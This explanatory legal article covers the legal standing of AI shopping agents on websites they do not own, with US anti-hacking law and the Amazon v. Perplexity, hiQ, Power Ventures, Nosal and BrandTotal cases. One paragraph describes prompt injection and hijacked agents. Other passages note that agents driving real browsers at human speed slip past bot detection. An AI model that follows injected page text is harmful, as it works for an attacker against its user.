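# The Legal Standing of AI Agents on Websites They Do Not Own

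## How AI agents use other people's websites, and which laws apply

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding and buying a product, with little or no human input between steps. Many agents work on ordinary websites, using the same links, buttons and forms as people. They can do this even if the company that runs the site (the site operator) has built nothing for them and has not agreed to the visit. Some operators object, and in November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops inside customers' Amazon accounts.

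The laws that courts apply to such visits mostly predate AI agents. In the United States, they include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking statute, and state counterparts such as California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Contract law governs a site's terms of service, which are the operator's conditions for using the site. Some old property claims may also apply to visits to someone else's server. Which of these laws applies to a given visit, and who is legally responsible for it, depends heavily on which computer sent which message.

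### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user wants to buy a box of printer paper for under $40 from a large online store and has an agent built into their laptop's browser.

1. The user types the request into a chat panel in the browser.
2. The browser asks the store's server for a page and displays it, as any browser would.
3. A program inside the browser, which engineers call the harness, captures what is on the screen and sends it with the user's request to the server of the agent provider, the company that offers the agent. The capture can be a screenshot or the text and code of the page.
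4. The AI model on that server works out the next move and returns an instruction, for example to type "printer paper" into the search box.
5. The harness carries out the instruction in the browser by typing, scrolling or clicking.
6. The click makes the browser send a new request to the store's server. A new page arrives, and steps 3 to 6 repeat until the order goes through.

Only the user's browser contacts the store, in steps 2 and 6. The best-documented agent of this kind is Perplexity's Comet browser, because the lawsuit forced both sides to explain it. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in the case, stresses in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The appeals court adopted that description, and EFF reports that the judges said it "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". The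 judges also observed that the agent "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers, in a passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

Buying something on a website usually requires logging in. When a user signs in, the site generates a cookie, which the browser stores and sends back with every later request so that the site recognizes the account. An agent working in the same browser can use the same cookie. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former member of Mozilla's staff, explains that an agent with the user's cookies and passwords is "basically the user" as far as the site can tell, while an agent without them looks like any other anonymous visitor. The agent's provider doesn't need to hold the password for this to work, but it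 does receive what the page displays, which can include the user's order history if the agent opens it. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity's court brief says that the captures are limited to what the user could see in the window and that the company deletes them within 30 days.

### Local and cloud-hosted agents

The agent in the example is a local agent, which acts through a browser on the user's own machine and sends its requests from there. A cloud-hosted agent uses a browser on the provider's servers. The user's laptop sends the task and may show live progress, but the provider's machines fetch the pages, hold the cookies and send the clicks. For the agent to shop in the user's account, the user has to sign in through that remote browser or hand over a cookie from an existing session. The store receives requests from a data center instead of a home connection.

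This difference matters because the CFAA punishes unauthorized "access", which means entering a computer system or part of it, so a court must decide who entered. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers and that the users had. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The provider of a cloud-hosted agent cannot make that argument.

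In comments appended to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the Cablevision case, which involved a company's remote video-recording service. The court held that the customers, rather than the company, made the copies because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, and whether the same reasoning applies to anti-hacking law is an open question.

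Engineers tend to find the distinction between the two designs unconvincing. Educated Guesswork points out that a provider could run a smaller model inside the browser instead of on a server and still control the agent through software updates. Conversely, a company could use its customers' browsers as relays, sending them instructions unrelated to anything the customers asked for. The traffic would come from the customers' homes, but most technologists would say the company was the visitor. So the origin of a request is easy to prove in court but is only weak evidence of who controls it.

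### What a site operator can see and do

Every request carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software that sent it. The sender can write anything in it. Chrome's own string contains the names of rival browsers because sites once served worse pages to browsers they did not recognize. Comet sends Chrome's string, as does Vivaldi, an ordinary browser. Amazon calls this false identification in its complaint, while Educated Guesswork regards it as common practice among small browsers. An operator cannot tell from the string whether a person or an agent is using the site.

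Operators can also publish a robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to stay off some or all pages but doesn't block them by itself. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how this voluntary system, along with some simple detection, worked tolerably well until about 2024. Detection meant looking for network addresses with bad reputations, traces of a browser running without a screen, or requests arriving faster than a human could click. Agents that drive a real browser at human speed show few of these signs.

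The most common active barrier is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or a check that runs in the background to tell people from programs. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) found bot-defense products on about 19% of 29.9 million live business domains, most of them using Google's reCAPTCHA. According to the report, reCAPTCHA probably often protects only a contact form. Software that solves CAPTCHAs is easy to get.

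Outright blocking is growing faster. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, sorts automated visitors by purpose into categories that include search, training and agents. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced that from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare would block agents by default on pages that carry advertising, for domains new to its service, though owners can change the setting. They reason that an ad signals that the owner wants a human to see the page. Among customers of the security firm HUMAN, the share of agent traffic blocked rose from 8.2% in April (PPC Land, *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*) to 21.9% by August (HUMAN Security, *State of Agentic Traffic*, 2026).

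These blocks most affect agents that identify themselves. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues visited 555 merchant sites with two programs that openly identified themselves, a simple bot and an automated browser. Neither program could read even the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The figure was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The sample consists of merchants that two payment processors name as clients, so it provides little evidence about small shops.

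Websites that block bots more aggressively also block some human visitors. They also cannot determine a program's purpose from its behavior alone. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) notes that a program that browses quickly and checks out may be someone's shopping assistant or a fraud operation, and that the two behave the same way.

A website operator can suspend an agent's account if it knows which one the agent is using, and it can send a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, if it knows which company makes the agent. Amazon sent one to Perplexity in late 2025, shortly before it sued. The letter does not block the agent's traffic, but it makes it hard for the recipient to claim later that it did not know the operator objected, which mattered in several of the leading cases.

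### How much traffic agents generate

Estimates of bots' share of web traffic range from about a third to well over half. Cloudflare put bots at 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, and the security company Thales puts them at 53% of traffic, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). TechnologyChecker, using Cloudflare's data, puts them at 35.49% for the third quarter of 2026. The estimates differ because they measure different traffic. TechnologyChecker's figure covers all web requests, Cloudflare's covers only requests for pages, and Thales's covers the sites it defends, where bots concentrate.

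Most of those bots are crawlers for search engines or AI training, and only a small share are agents. In TechnologyChecker's figures, visits triggered by a user's request made up 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter, compared with 47.62% for training. But agent traffic is growing fast. Osmonbekov reports that HUMAN measured a 7,851% rise in one year in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms, and a further 27% rise in August 2026 alone. These figures probably undercount agents, since they leave out any that pass for people.

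In HUMAN's August data, 80% of agent activity was searching and reading product pages or articles, and 2.1% was checkout and payment. Comet accounted for 40.7% of the traffic and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome accounted for 22%, so agents working in the user's own browser made up well over half. The mix had changed by the shopping week after Thanksgiving, when HUMAN attributed roughly 70% of agent activity on retail sites to Muse, an agent from Meta (Prior, 2026, *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*). A ruling that depends on how one product routes its requests may therefore cover a much smaller share of the market a few months later.

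Agent purchases have also grown steeply from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, counted 197 times as many agent orders that week as in the 2025 peak season. Those orders averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Only 20% of them went through a commerce protocol, a channel that shops open for agents. Agents still placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026).

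### Who can sue whom, and for what

A visit involves the user, the agent provider, the site operator and the model developer. The model developer is the company that trained the AI model the agent runs on, which is sometimes the agent provider and sometimes a supplier.

An attacker may also try to control the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text where the agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can work because a model reads the user's request and the page's content as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. No complete defense exists. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's is called a hijacked agent. The site operator may not notice the hijacking, because the requests still come from the same browser with the same cookie.

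The agent is not on the list of parties because the law treats it as neither a person nor a party that anyone can sue. In a passage McCarthy quotes, the Ninth Circuit wrote that an agent, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were interpreting one word of the CFAA, "whoever", and said expressly that they were not deciding who is responsible for an agent under other laws. But an agent has no assets to pay damages and cannot go to prison, so a claim under any of these laws has to be brought against a human being or a company.

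A website can bring a contract claim only against someone who agreed to its terms. Sites such as Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* have terms that restrict automated access, and the user is normally the one who accepted them. If the claim succeeds, the site is compensated for the loss the breach caused, which may be close to zero for a single shopping trip. Closing the user's account is often more effective and doesn't require going to court.

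Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on an agreement, so it can apply to a provider or an attacker who never accepted the site's terms. Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with someone's movable property, can apply to servers. Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is a natural claim when a hijacked agent causes a loss. Courts can award damages for either and order the conduct to stop. Pattison and colleagues note that trespass suits over automated traffic remain rare because the site's operator has to prove harm.

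Under the anti-hacking statutes, prosecutors can bring criminal charges punishable by a fine or prison, and a private party that has suffered a loss can sue for compensation and a court order. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids conduct while a lawsuit is still being decided. The Ninth Circuit set that order aside in August. Criminal and private cases depend on the same statutory wording, so a broad reading that a company wins in a commercial dispute also makes more conduct criminal. This worried the judges in Amazon's case because, McCarthy reports, ordinary people could have faced criminal liability under Amazon's theory for using an agent to shop.

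## What the US anti-hacking statute forbids

The CFAA is section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit's opinion on the Comet browser, Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts that the original 1984 version covered only government computers and those holding national-security or financial data. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", a term that now covers nearly every machine on the internet.

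Subsection (a) lists seven offenses, and a prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove every element of the one they choose. The two that matter most for AI agents are § 1030(a)(2), which covers getting into a computer and obtaining information, and § 1030(a)(5), which covers damage.

### Entering a computer and obtaining information

A person violates § 1030(a)(2) by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or by exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a protected computer. Amazon won its injunction against Perplexity under this provision.

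The entry must be intentional, whether it is to a whole system or to a part such as a folder or database, so someone who ends up in another person's account by accident commits no offense. A harmful purpose isn't required, so deliberately logging in to a stranger's account just to look around meets this element.

Congress did not define "authorization", but it defined exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Roughly, "without authorization" covers outsiders, such as someone with a stolen password, while "exceeds authorized access" covers insiders, such as a warehouse worker who may use the stock system but gets into the payroll folder. An agent using a customer's valid password doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it has the customer's permission but not the store's.

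The visitor must also obtain information, so a claim can fail against a program that only fills in a form. The Irish airline Ryanair lost its (a)(2) claim against the travel site Booking.com on this point. In the District of Delaware's *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025), Judge William Bryson explains that the payment page behind Ryanair's login held only what the user had typed in, such as card numbers. A shopping agent usually receives more information than that. In Amazon's case, the trial judge found strong evidence that Perplexity obtained private account information.

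The last element, a protected computer, is rarely in doubt. The term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one outside the United States if its use affects American commerce. Ryanair and Booking.com are European companies, and Ryanair's servers are in Europe. But Ryanair's technology chief testified that the airline sold about five million flights to American customers in 2023, which was enough to satisfy this element.

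A first (a)(2) offense normally carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, furthered another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A company that runs agents as a business would probably meet the "commercial advantage" condition even if it stole nothing. Prosecutors have discretion, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security research.

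### Causing damage

Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offenses, with different mental states:

- Under (a)(5)(A), a person knowingly sends code, a command or other information, or causes something else to send it, and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorization. A first offense carries up to ten years in prison.
- Under (a)(5)(B), a person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage, which means ignoring a known risk. The maximum for a first offense is five years.
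- Under (a)(5)(C), a person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and causes both damage and loss. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove any state of mind about the harm, and the maximum for a first offense is one year.

The ten-year and five-year maximums apply only if the offense causes a listed harm, such as $5,000 in losses, physical injury or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum for (A) and (B) is also one year. If someone knowingly or recklessly causes a death through an (a)(5)(A) offense, the sentence can be life in prison.

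Section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require access. A defendant can violate it by sending code or a command that intentionally causes damage "without authorization", a phrase that here applies to the damage rather than the access. An employee who holds every password in the company can therefore commit this offense by deliberately wiping its files. Perplexity won its appeal by arguing that it had not accessed Amazon's computers, but that argument would not help a defendant accused under (a)(5)(A). The accuser would have to show that the defendant meant to cause damage, which would be very hard if the defendant's agent only makes purchases.

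Offenses (B) and (C) do require access "without authorization". Exceeding authorized access is not enough, so they don't cover a visitor who has permission to use a system and goes too far inside it. Someone who breaks in on purpose and crashes the server by accident can be guilty under (C). A jury convicted the man who wrote the 1988 Morris worm under an earlier version of the statute, although prosecutors had not proved that he meant to do damage.

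The statute defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, software or a computer system. Copying a price list leaves the list intact, so ordinary scraping causes no damage in this sense. Disabling part of a website causes damage, and filling its database with false entries can too.

### When a company can sue

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue, but not for the negligent design of software. The plaintiff must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The conduct must involve one of five kinds of harm. Four of them seldom arise in disputes over websites: interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal government computers. So companies usually must prove the fifth, a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. If they rely on it alone,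 they can recover only economic damages.

The statute defines "loss" more narrowly than everyday usage does. It covers a victim's reasonable costs, such as those of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring data, and revenue lost because of an interruption of service. The Supreme Court has read this definition as focused on technological harms. If an agent steers shoppers past a store's advertisements, the missing ad revenue probably doesn't count, because nothing interrupted the service.

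It is less clear whether the cost of keeping an agent out counts as "loss." The trial judge in Amazon's case counted the many hours employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet, and put the total well above $5,000. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on "access" and expressly left the scope of "loss" undecided.

### How Ryanair lost a case it had won

Ryanair did not want online travel agencies to resell its tickets. It sent them cease-and-desist letters and built a program called Shield to block their bots. Booking.com sold Ryanair flights anyway, through a vendor called Etraveli.

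In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com, with intent to defraud, had induced the vendor to enter the login-protected part of Ryanair's site without authorization, and that this caused damage. It awarded Ryanair exactly $5,000, the statutory minimum loss. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, argues that no real loss would match that minimum to the cent, and attributes the award to a confusing jury instruction.

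Judge Bryson overturned the verdict on January 22, 2025, after going through Ryanair's claimed losses item by item. Ryanair had claimed about $177,000 for the year to February 2023. It calculated most of this by assigning Booking.com 2.8% of its total costs from travel-agency bookings, matching the company's share of those bookings.

| Cost | Claimed | Proved, at most | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
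| Online identity checks | $9,912 | $0 | Ryanair charged its customers for the checks |
| Customer-service staff | $112,000 | $0 | Ryanair could not show how much of their time went to problems with Booking.com's data |
| Hosting Shield | $5,361.67 | $2,457.72 | Ryanair had cost records for only half of the year |
| Booking-system fees | $49,234 | $0 | Ryanair paid the same fee however a customer booked |

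For Shield, the judge started from hosting costs of $109,719.68 over the six months for which there were records. He attributed 80% of that to the part of the site behind the login, and 2.8% of that portion to Booking.com. Booking.com calculated that even a full year at that rate would have come to only $4,886.22.

Ryanair did prove damage. Booking.com had supplied email addresses and card details that did not belong to the passengers, and the judge held that this impaired the integrity of Ryanair's data. He also accepted evidence that Booking.com was partly responsible for a surge of failed payment requests in October 2023, which disabled currency conversion for two hours. The CFAA sets no minimum amount of damage, but Ryanair still could not sue without $5,000 in loss.

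A site operator that sues over agents may also have trouble showing $5,000 in losses. If it spreads the cost of a general bot-blocking system across all automated visitors, any one agent provider's share may be tiny. Amazon avoided this problem by counting the hours spent specifically on Comet. That is better evidence of who caused the cost, but it also lets a large company reach $5,000 quickly by assigning a few engineers to the problem.

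Ryanair has appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and some neighboring states. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025), the airline disputes the ruling on loss, while Booking.com argues that it never violated the CFAA. The Third Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Gates up or gates down

The Supreme Court's main decision on the CFAA is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorized access, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*).

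Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relied heavily on the word "so" in the definition of exceeding authorized access. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* explains that the majority took "entitled so to obtain" to mean entitled to obtain information through the access the user has. Van Buren's login opened the database, so his reasons for opening it were irrelevant. Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, and likewise a particular area within it. If Van Buren had got into personnel files that his login did not open, he would have exceeded his authorized access.

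The majority also worried that the government's reading would make many people criminals. The Federalist Society's *Van Buren v. United States* quotes the majority's warning about "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, relied on ordinary property law, under which permission to use something can depend on the purpose. For example, a valet may park a car but not take it for a joyride.

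In a footnote, Barrett left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or also limits written into contracts and policies. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work she cited five times, had urged the Court to require a technical barrier, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation finds the footnote odd because most of the opinion suggests that only technical barriers count. It reports Kerr's suggestion that Barrett may have needed the footnote to keep her six-vote majority.

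The footnote matters a great deal for sites that ban agents in their terms of service. If only technical barriers count, a written ban does not restrict access under the statute. If written rules count too, breaking the ban could be a federal crime. The opinion suggests, however, that not every rule can be made into a limit on access by changing its wording. The government had argued that a ban on using a database for non-police purposes restricted access, whereas a ban on using its information for those purposes did not. The Court refused to let criminal liability depend on that difference in wording.

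In August 2025 the Third Circuit held in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* that employees with legitimate access don't violate the CFAA by breaking computer-use policies unless there is evidence of "code-based hacking", according to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025). The case involved two employees of a debt-collection firm who had shared passwords against company policy. The judges wrote that "the gates were up, even if the road signs" told the women to turn around, as quoted by the law firm Ogletree. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026).

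Judges could still treat an uninvited website visitor differently from an employee, whose employer has already let them into the system. But the same court is hearing Ryanair's appeal, and Booking.com will probably cite the decision.

### Why courts read the statute narrowly in civil suits too

Under the rule of lenity, judges who find a criminal statute truly ambiguous choose the reading that favors the defendant. The usual reasons are that legislators should decide what is a crime and that people should be able to know this in advance.

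The rule also applied to Amazon's civil lawsuit, because civil and criminal cases depend on the same wording. The Ninth Circuit adopted this reasoning in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009). LVRC, which ran an addiction treatment center, sued a former employee who had emailed its documents to himself while he worked there. The company argued that he lost permission to use its computers once he acted against its interests. The judges disagreed, partly because nothing in the CFAA would have warned him that disloyalty could make permitted access a crime.

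Three years later the full Ninth Circuit went further in *United States v. Nosal* (*Nosal I*). David Nosal had left an executive-search firm and persuaded former colleagues to download material from its confidential database for his new business. They had valid logins, but company policy forbade this use. The court held that breaking such a policy did not exceed authorized access. The Supreme Court reached much the same result nine years later in *Van Buren*.

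In Amazon's case, Judge Smith used lenity as a second reason for ruling against the company. He noted that Amazon's theory would have let prosecutors charge shoppers with conspiracy or aiding and abetting. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) raises a similar concern about journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study large platforms.

Smith acknowledged that lenity has limits. It helps a defendant only when the statute is genuinely unclear, so it would do little for the maker of an agent that guesses passwords.

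### California's broader wording

Plaintiffs in California often add a claim under the CDAFA, which dates from 1987. The provision Amazon used applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. Unlike § 1030(a)(2), it doesn't require the person to obtain information. The CDAFA also has no $5,000 minimum for private suits, so a plaintiff with losses as small as Ryanair's could still sue under it.

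The CDAFA also defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to receive input or process data. Read literally, this could cover an agent provider that tells a customer's browser what to click. Smith accepted that the definition might be broader than the CFAA's but held that the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access. The court concluded that it was the user, so Amazon's state claim failed along with its federal one. California's courts have the final say on what the CDAFA means, and they could give more weight to the word "causes".

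## Whose permission counts: the scraping and account-access cases

Congress did not specify in the CFAA whether the site operator, the account holder, or both must authorize a visit. Judges have partly answered this in cases about scrapers (programs that collect data from web pages), social-media tools and departing employees. Most of the leading decisions come from the Ninth Circuit. Roughly, its judges have found that nobody needs permission to view a page open to everyone, and that a user's permission can be enough to enter an account until the site operator expressly withdraws its own permission.

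### Pages open to everyone

The data company hiQ Labs used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles that members had made public. It sold employers one product that flagged staff whom rivals might recruit and another that summarized their workforce's skills. LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, and one accepted an award there. But in May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter that cited the CFAA. Within about a month, LinkedIn's chief executive talked on television about building products from the same data.

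hiQ sued first. It claimed that LinkedIn was wrongfully disrupting its contracts with customers such as eBay. LinkedIn replied that hiQ could have no right under state law to data it obtained by violating the CFAA. A trial judge granted hiQ a preliminary injunction, which required LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and stop blocking hiQ from public profiles. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court told it in 2021 to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 it reached the same result.

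In the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), Judge Marsha Berzon reasoned that the word "authorization" implies a place where people ordinarily need permission. If a shopping mall open to everyone excludes one customer, most people would say that the customer was banned, not that the customer lacked authorization. She found support in a House committee's 1984 comparison of the offense to "breaking and entering," made when none of the computers the statute covered were open to the public.

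Berzon then applied the Supreme Court's gates test. If a computer requires permission, the gate is up for people who have it and down for people who don't. She wrote that a computer that hosts public web pages "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place".

On this reasoning, neither LinkedIn's letter nor its technical defenses made a difference under the CFAA, because the profiles were still public. LinkedIn's robots.txt file disallowed most bots, and its systems blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day. Berzon added that a public website can also contain areas that require authorization, and that entering those areas without authorization would violate the statute.

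The court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary order in place. A plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win, but the Ninth Circuit accepts less when denying the order would hurt the plaintiff much more than granting it would hurt the defendant. hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the order, so it needed only to raise "serious questions" about the law. Berzon went a little further and wrote that viewing public data is "likely" not access without authorization. Pattison and colleagues overstate the decision when they treat it as having settled that logged-out visits cannot violate this part of the CFAA.

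The ruling also leaves a store some room to argue that its case is different. Berzon noted that LinkedIn's members own what they post, and she worried that companies could build "information monopolies" by choosing who may use data they do not own. A store that wrote its own product descriptions could say this concern doesn't apply, although the argument about gates doesn't depend on ownership. Berzon also didn't address public pages that an agent opens while signed in to a user's account, which is how many shopping agents work.

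A website operator that loses on the CFAA can still try other claims. Berzon mentioned trespass, copyright and breach of contract. *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that hiQ later lost to LinkedIn on contract.

### Accounts and the cease-and-desist letter

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. *Catching Up on Ninth Circuit CFAA Jurisprudence*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that users gave Power their Facebook passwords and Power's automated scripts logged in for them. This is close to what a cloud-hosted agent does today.

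In December 2008 Power offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. If a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on their Facebook profile to promote the offer. More than 60,000 promotional emails went out through Facebook's system. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1, the day it learned of the campaign, and asked it to join Facebook Connect, the approved channel for outside developers. Power resisted, and Facebook then blocked its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Power switched to other addresses.

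In the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Power Ventures*, Judge Susan Graber distinguished between Power's access before and after it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent allowed it to use Facebook's computers. She compared this to letting a friend log on to an email account. After the letter, Power also needed Facebook's permission, which it no longer had.

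Graber explained this with an analogy. Someone wants to borrow jewelry from a friend's safe deposit box, and the friend lends them the key. They go to the bank carrying a shotgun, and the bank throws them out and bans them. The key doesn't entitle them to come back, because they also need the bank's permission to enter the building.

Graber did not require Facebook to have a good reason, although the shotgun in her example gives the bank one. Under her rule, the bank could also ban an unarmed friend, and a store could ban an agent that behaves exactly like a careful human shopper.

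She was stricter about how the operator gives notice. Breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Neither does getting around an IP block, because a blocked person may never notice the block or may think a roommate caused it. Facebook sent a letter to Power individually, making clear that Power could no longer use Facebook's computers, and Power's emails showed that it understood. Its chief executive, Steven Vachani, wrote that the company should prepare for Facebook to block it and should turn the dispute into a "national battle that gets us huge attention".

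An operator may try to avoid writing letters by stating in its terms that any use of an agent ends permission immediately. Graber expressly left open what happens when an "automatic boilerplate revocation" follows a breach of the terms. She also contrasted an individual letter with the "permission skirmishes that ordinary Internet users may face", which suggests she would have hesitated to treat a pop-up warning to a shopper like such a letter.

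The date of the letter also limited the damages. The trial court originally awarded Facebook about $3 million in statutory damages, on claims that included one under an anti-spam law, but the Ninth Circuit set that award aside. Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016, later updated) reports that in 2017 the trial court awarded almost $80,000 under the CFAA, counting only the period after the letter. The sum covered Facebook's technical measures against Power and the cost of trying to negotiate an end to the campaign. The court also issued a permanent injunction, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the award and the injunction in 2019. Vachani was personally liable too, because the promotion was his idea and he directed it.

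### Borrowed passwords

The Ninth Circuit's second decision on David Nosal, a former executive recruiter, concerned events after he and two colleagues had left their search firm, Korn/Ferry. The firm canceled their logins, but Nosal's former assistant stayed on at his request. Three times in 2005, the two colleagues used her password, with her agreement, to get into the firm's confidential database, once downloading information on 2,400 executives. A jury convicted Nosal of helping them, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

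In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), known as *Nosal II*, the Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction by two votes to one. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that revoking someone's access "closes both the front door and the back door". Nosal's former assistant could use the firm's database herself, but she had no authority to readmit people the firm had shut out. Nosal argued that the CFAA covers only people who get around a technological barrier. McKeown found no such requirement in the statute, and added that a password is a technological barrier anyway.

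Judge Reinhardt, who dissented in *United States v. Nosal*, would have held that consensual password sharing isn't the kind of hacking the CFAA covers, even if the borrower's own login has been canceled. *Password-sharing case divides Ninth Circuit in Nosal II*, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, supports the majority's result on these facts but finds its analysis less helpful than it could have been.

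McKeown's answer to worries about ordinary password sharing only partly applies to AI agents. She said that asking a spouse to log in to an email account and print a boarding pass was nothing like Nosal's conduct, partly because prosecutors had charged him under § 1030(a)(4), which requires an intent to defraud. Section 1030(a)(2), the provision at issue in Amazon's case, has no such requirement, so neither a person who lends an agent a password nor the company that runs the agent can rely on that safeguard.

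Employees and customers also differ in what they control. Korn/Ferry owned the database and decided who could use it, so the assistant had nothing of her own to share. Graber accepted that Facebook's users controlled their own data and pages. A shopper who asks an agent to check an order therefore has a better claim to give permission than Nosal's assistant did, but under *Power Ventures* the shopper's permission isn't enough once the operator objects.

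### Software on the user's own machine

BrandTotal, an advertising consultancy, studied which ads people saw on social networks. It gave volunteers gift cards for installing UpVoice, a browser extension that sent BrandTotal data while they used Facebook. In October 2020, Facebook (now Meta) had Google remove the extension from its store and then sued. *Can Facebook Stop Data Snarfers?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the court treated the lawsuit as ending BrandTotal's permission, just as Facebook's letter had ended Power's.

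In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd* (2022), Judge Joseph Spero of the Northern District of California describes several ways BrandTotal had collected data. Older versions of its software made a volunteer's browser request extra information from Facebook's servers. A redesigned version, UpVoice 2021, recorded only ad data that Facebook had already sent during normal browsing. BrandTotal also visited public pages from its own servers, used Facebook accounts it had bought or created, and hired contractors to view restricted ads through their own accounts.

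Spero held that UpVoice 2021 did not violate the CFAA, because it analyzed data on the volunteers' computers and did not contact Meta's servers. He thought the statute was ambiguous at most and applied the rule of lenity. He limited this holding to software that people install and use without direction from BrandTotal.

He reached the opposite conclusion about the older software, although it also ran in volunteers' browsers with their consent. BrandTotal could have stopped it from collecting data after Meta withdrew permission, but did not do so until February 2021. A local shopping agent resembles the older software in one important respect, since both cause the browser to send new requests. When the Ninth Circuit compared Comet with BrandTotal's software in 2026, it considered only UpVoice 2021 and found the comparison imperfect because Comet does more than passively collect data.

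Courthouse News reported that Meta also won on the accounts BrandTotal had bought or created, but lost on the contractors. Spero, citing *Van Buren*, held that a company may hire someone who is allowed into a system to fetch data from it, even if the company is not allowed in. This is hard to reconcile with Graber's statement that "the enlisting of a third party to aid in access will not excuse liability". One possible distinction is that the contractors had their own valid accounts, whereas Nosal's colleagues had lost theirs and logged in as someone else.

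For public pages, Spero followed *hiQ*, even though Facebook limited repeated visits to them. Otherwise, he reasoned, a newspaper reader who reached the monthly limit of free articles on a computer could commit a crime by reading more on a phone.

Meta still had to prove at trial that it had lost at least $5,000. It had spent about $98,000 on its response, but a jury would have to decide how much of that related to BrandTotal's unauthorized visits. Under California's CDAFA, which has no minimum loss, Meta won that part of the case without a trial.

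| Case | Public page or account | User's consent | Notice from the site | Technical block | Outcome under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
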